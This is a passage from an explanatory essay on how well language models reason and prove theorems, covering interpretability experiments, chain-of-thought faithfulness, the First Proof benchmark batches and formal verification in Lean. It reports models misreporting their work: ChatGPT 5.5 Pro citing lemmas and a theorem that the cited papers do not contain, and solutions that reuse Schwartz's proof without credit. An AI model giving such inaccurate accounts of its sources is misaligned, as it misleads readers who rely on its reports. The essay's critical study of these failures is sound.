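McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the internal vectors of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, then replaced the model's vectors for the input with those from the equation. They did this for six tasks, including arithmetic and syllogisms, and the model's answers changed little. The largest gap in performance was 2.36%, in arithmetic, according to The Insider's *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста*.

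The researchers could also edit the model's internal representation of a sentence. When they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, the model treated "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". According to The Insider, such edits worked about 90% of the time. The equation also handled words in roles they had not filled in its training examples, so it had not simply stored each combination separately.

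This is good evidence that a language model can represent the structure that deduction needs. It is weaker evidence about the deduction, because the experiment replaced the model's representation of the problem, but the model still worked out the answer with its own weights. GPT-OSS-20b solved only 76% of the syllogisms before any replacement, so a well-structured representation evidently does not guarantee a valid conclusion.

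### Methods in the training data

The circuits do not show where a model learned its methods. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied the influence of individual pretraining documents on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training.

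The most influential documents often contained the answer for factual questions, but rarely for simple mathematics problems. The same documents tended to influence responses to different mathematics problems of the same type, and many of them showed how to carry out the method in formulas or code. For example, a program that divides the difference in height by the horizontal distance could be useful for finding the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8), even if the document containing it never mentions the answer, 3.

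The result counts against the idea that the models had stored answers to these problems. It doesn't show whether they used a general procedure or approximate retrieval, because a model could also retrieve a method and adapt it. The estimates are approximate and cover about five million documents, a small part of the training data. The models also had no reasoning training.

### Sound methods and false explanations

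An unfaithful explanation does not prove that the model made no inference. Suppose the model adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total as 92 and working out separately that the last digit is 5. If the estimate is never off by more than 4, the total must lie between 88 and 96, and the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. These two steps guarantee the right answer, even though the model describes a different method, carrying the 1. The explanation does not show whether the model's estimates are always that close.

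A faithful explanation can also describe an invalid inference. Suppose a model solves the island puzzle about "at least one of us" with the invalid rule that only an honest person would admit such a thing. Changing that rule in its chain of thought would change its answer, so a causal test would correctly count the step as one the model used. The Northeastern and Berkeley score, by design, doesn't distinguish steps that helped from steps that did harm.

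In its written steps for graph-colouring problems, DeepSeek R1 invented edges, and these contributed to wrong answers. The steps were faithful in this respect because they accurately reflected what went wrong.

Some definitions blur this difference. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts a chain as unfaithful if the model constructed the steps afterwards to justify an answer, or if the chain has gaps or contradictions. But a chain with gaps or contradictions may be an accurate record of bad reasoning.

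Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. A complete proof is an exception, because anyone who can check it can confirm that the conclusion follows, regardless of what happened inside the model. But users still can't tell from that check whether the model will reason soundly on the next problem.

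## Unpublished and open mathematical problems

A model's valid proof may still be a copy of a published one. Mathematicians therefore also test models on problems whose solutions are not online. Some are open problems. Others come from mathematicians who have solved them but not yet published the solutions, so they already know the answer and roughly how much work it took.

### Ten questions and a week to answer them

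The main test of unpublished problems is *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which eleven mathematicians began in February 2026 with ten questions from their own research. Most were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger theorem, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. The group first tried about 20 candidates on models such as GPT-5.2 Pro, with data sharing switched off, and kept only the questions for which the models didn't find an existing answer. The group then gave the public a week to try the questions before releasing its own proofs.

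The results were hard to interpret because anyone could take part and nobody formally graded the answers. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems. The organisers found some solutions almost impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much people had guided the models. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI thought at least six of its own solutions were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of them. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* says that for some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts.

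### Thirty referees

For the second batch, the organisers ran every test themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems from other mathematicians, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The contributors tried the problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, under terms that stopped the companies from keeping the data, and these models solved none of the final ten. The screening was meant to exclude problems that a standard approach or a nearby published proof would settle, so the set is probably harder than a random sample of unpublished lemmas.

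OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and three academic teams entered software harnesses that call public models many times and have them check each other's work. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then met at Harvard to grade the solutions under code names. Two or three experts read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. The first two ratings count as passes.

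| System | Main model | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | – | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Scientific American reported the best system's score as "six or seven" because some verdicts were close. ProofCouncil also failed one problem because of a technical fault at OpenAI. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it mainly relied on, solved that problem without a harness. Separate faults corrupted parts of Momus's run.

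An answer could pass without being complete. The third problem is about a vote in which the members' weights add up to 1 and each member independently votes yes with probability $p$. The task is to find every $p$ for which the yes votes have a total weight of at least $p$ with probability at least $p$, however the weights are divided. The value $p = 0.4$ fails because the weights could be divided equally among three members. At least two of them would then have to vote yes to reach a weight of 0.4, and the chance of that is $3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$, which is less than 0.4.

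The contributors suspect that every $p$ up to 1/3 works, but they could prove it only for $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. Their main insight was a link to a known conjecture about sums of numbers. ProofCouncil missed this link, but it proved the claim for $p = 1/k$ for every positive whole number $k$, and for $p = 2/k$ when $k$ is at least 6. The second result appears to be new, and the referees passed the solution.

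ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed far more, but its proof relied on two lemmas that are not in the works it cited. A slightly weaker version of one lemma would imply a form of a conjecture that is still open. On the fourth problem, which no system solved, the model quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. It attributed this theorem to a paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author, but the paper does not contain it.

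The referees often complained that solutions covered routine steps in great detail and skipped the hardest ones, much as the models of 2025 had on the USAMO. OpenAI may have encouraged this by instructing the model not to return "until a complete proof is achieved". ProofCouncil presented its answer to the fourth problem as only partial.

### A theorem about paper bands

The second problem is the clearest case of a model using a similar problem. A Möbius band is made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining the ends. In a paper published in 2025, the mathematician Richard Schwartz proved that the strip must be more than $\sqrt 3$ (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he cut the strip into triangles and let each triangle's edge on the strip's border shrink and its other two edges grow. His published theorem does not cover these distorted bands. A solver would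 have to find a new proof, or recognise that the old one was relevant and rework it.

Three systems reworked the old proof, and the referees accepted all three versions. Momus identified the same resemblance as the other three, but it alone applied Schwartz's theorem directly to the distorted bands without checking that the theorem still applied. The referees rejected its solution.

Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. So how impressive a system's solution is depends on whether it used his paper, which none of the three solutions made clear. Two never cited the paper, although both reused its labels for points and one followed it line by line in places. The third cited it only as background for a different part of the argument. Besides being unfair to the author, missing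 citations make it harder to judge what a model has done, because a reader who didn't know the paper could have taken any of these proofs for an original discovery.

Other problems had no such model to follow. The seventh asks whether a kind of shape, built from ways of pairing up the letters of a word, can always be shrunk to a point. The shape's definition appears to be new. Its inventors spent two or three hours trying to prove part of the claim, then found a counterexample almost at once. All four systems, including Momus, also found counterexamples, so the unfamiliar definition did not stop them from solving an otherwise fairly easy problem.

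The fifth problem, which was much harder, was to determine whether an equation with random noise can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The contributors needed four to five weeks to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil proved it in a different way for $313 and obtained a stronger intermediate result than they had. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless, and the referees considered its use of known tools new.

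### Points for leaving a page blank

The third batch, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and changed the scoring. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could now score below zero, while a blank page or a result presented as partial scored zero for correctness. Referees graded exposition and credit to earlier work separately. A solution passed if the referees' average correctness score was at least 0.5.

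First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system:

| System | Models | Passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and four others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt per problem | – | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. First Proof (2026) reports a cost of $36 for GPT-6 Astra and $1,888 for ProofCouncil, so the two extra problems ProofCouncil solved cost about $926 each. A harness can also make results worse, as with MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than the model did alone.

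Siege left some problems blank and lost no points for doing so under the new scoring. Humanize submitted wrong proofs instead. This contrast suggests that developers can build systems that decline to answer, though Siege may also have held back proofs that would have passed.

Citations improved, but referees still judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The writing was often poor too, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

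First Proof reports that OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than in the second batch. ProofCouncil's gain seems to include the problem it lost to the technical fault. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. A system that would have risked a doubtful proof in June had a reason to submit nothing in October. Each batch also had only ten problems, so the standard error of the difference between five passes and seven is itself about two problems. The models probably improved between June and October, but these two scores can't establish by how much.

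### Points one unit apart

People had already solved every problem in First Proof, but the unit distance problem was open from 1946, when Paul Erdős posed it, until an OpenAI model solved it in May 2026. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among $n$ points on a plane. With four points, a square with unit sides gives four such pairs, and two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five.

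For large $n$, Erdős used a square grid. On a grid of whole numbers, each point away from the border has 12 others at distance exactly 5, such as those reached by going 5 across, or 3 across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these distances into 1 and gives about $6n$ pairs, since each pair involves two points. At distance 65, each point away from the border has 36 such points, which gives about $18n$ pairs after shrinking by 65. Better choices of distance make the count grow slightly faster than any fixed multiple of $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the count stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough.

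The model refuted the conjecture by finding a counterexample. It had to describe arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances, for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and arbitrarily large $n$, and prove that the count is right. A lucky guess is very unlikely to produce such a proof, though it can produce a correct AIME answer.

OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, so outsiders can check the proof but can't see how many approaches the model tried or which known results led it to the construction.

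Checking can also take several rounds. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, including one about unit distances in the plane. A checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each that OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. The *Notes* promote the tool, so the examples may be favourable, but the experts' confirmation makes the mistakes hard to dismiss.

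In another of its examples, a mathematician had GPT-6 Pro draft a proof of a 2022 conjecture, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it. Similar models may miss the same errors, so three reviews by them are weaker evidence that a proof is correct than three independent reviews.

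In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their system, Ansatz, recorded a pass on all ten problems of First Proof's second batch, including the one about dilation that had defeated every official entrant. But a model did most of the approving, and they warn that its approval is not the same as validation by experts.

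### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof checker removes most of this doubt. Lean, the checker that AI companies use most in their announcements, requires the author to write both the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then tests whether every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, so fatigue and confident wording can't affect the check.

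If the check is imperfect, a model that keeps trying will eventually get a flawed proof accepted. Lean should accept no flawed proofs, so even thousands of attempts to prove a false theorem should fail, wasting only the money spent on them.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $2 - 3 = 0$ is a theorem. A translation that overlooks this can turn a hard problem into a different, easy one. Jiang and colleagues list other faults, including added assumptions, missing cases, weaker conclusions and placeholders where part of the proof should be.

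In August, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on ten results by OpenAI's Astra model that came with Lean proofs. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, called the results "big news" and ranked them above the unit distance result. None had been peer reviewed, and mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem and judge whether the result mattered.

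In October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger set, 722 manuscripts by a model that was not yet public. Many have Lean proofs, which leaves open whether the formal statement matches the informal one and whether the result is new. The others have not been formally checked, and OpenAI says they could contain errors. All eleven preprints contained mistakes, which is a reason to take that warning seriously, though those papers were not a random sample of the 722.

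Lean would accept a proof translated from someone else's published argument as readily as an original one, so it cannot show how a model found its proof. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) argues that current mathematical AI systems verify that a proof is correct but not that it is new, and cites the uncredited borrowing in First Proof's second batch as its example.

### How many problems the models tried

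Announcements of solved problems rarely mention failed attempts. If a company tries its model on 500 open problems and the model has a 2% chance of solving each, the company can expect about ten solutions to announce. Those proofs may all be valid, but a mathematician who tries the model on a single similar problem would still have a 98% chance of getting no solution.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported failures as well as successes in its FrontierMath Erdős run. AI solved two of 68 open problems, or about 3%, within a fixed budget. That is far below the scores in First Proof, but every First Proof problem is known to have a solution of a few pages, while an open Erdős problem may have no short solution. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) also aims to avoid selective reporting of successes, by testing models on conjectures drawn at random from recent papers.

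A problem listed as open may already have a published solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom's database listed them as open because he had not seen a solution. SiliconANGLE reports that GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published, and that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". To avoid this problem, First Proof's organisers search for existing solutions beforehand, and they discarded two candidates for the second batch after models found that the answers followed from published work.

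The essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) restates the prediction that AI will do research mathematics as the claim that some tools, at some expense and with some supervision, will succeed at some tasks at some rate. Two people who agree on every published result can still disagree about AI's mathematical ability because they have different tools, expenses, levels of supervision, tasks or success rates in mind.

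### Old techniques in new proofs

A model can't have recalled an unpublished answer, but it may have recalled the techniques and combined them. Mathematicians work the same way much of the time, though critics sometimes treat this as a lesser achievement. The human proof for the tenth problem in First Proof's second batch adapts an argument about groups to von Neumann algebras, a kind of infinite-dimensional structure. One of the proof's authors had published the original argument in 2024. Three systems made the same sort of transfer with Schwartz's proof.

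On the tenth problem, however, neither ProofCouncil nor ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave a complete proof. Both chose a workable strategy, adapting an argument about groups, but didn't properly establish the technical steps it depended on. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's version. The contributors had warned that arguments about groups don't always carry over, and that the subtle part is showing that this one does.

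Stored templates alone do not easily explain the successes. A template for paper bands would have led to Momus's mistake, and no template could have existed for the newly defined shapes in the seventh problem. Approximate retrieval explains more, because a model that reconstructs methods from many sources could combine them in new ways and then discard the combinations that fail a check. The procedure hypothesis fits the valid proofs equally well, but it does not explain ChatGPT's invented theorems as easily, since a solver that follows sound rules should detect when it has no proof of the key step.

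The check can involve more than one model. ProofCouncil has several models criticise each other's drafts, and Scientific American describes ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as several models in one framework. A valid proof from such a system is evidence that the whole system can reason to a sound conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about any one of its models, which may have written many unsound drafts that the others rejected.

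These tests also cover only part of mathematical research. First Proof's organisers point out that choosing questions and inventing definitions matter at least as much as proving theorems, but they have no way yet to test whether AI can do either. People chose every problem in the three batches and had already found the concepts needed to state it.
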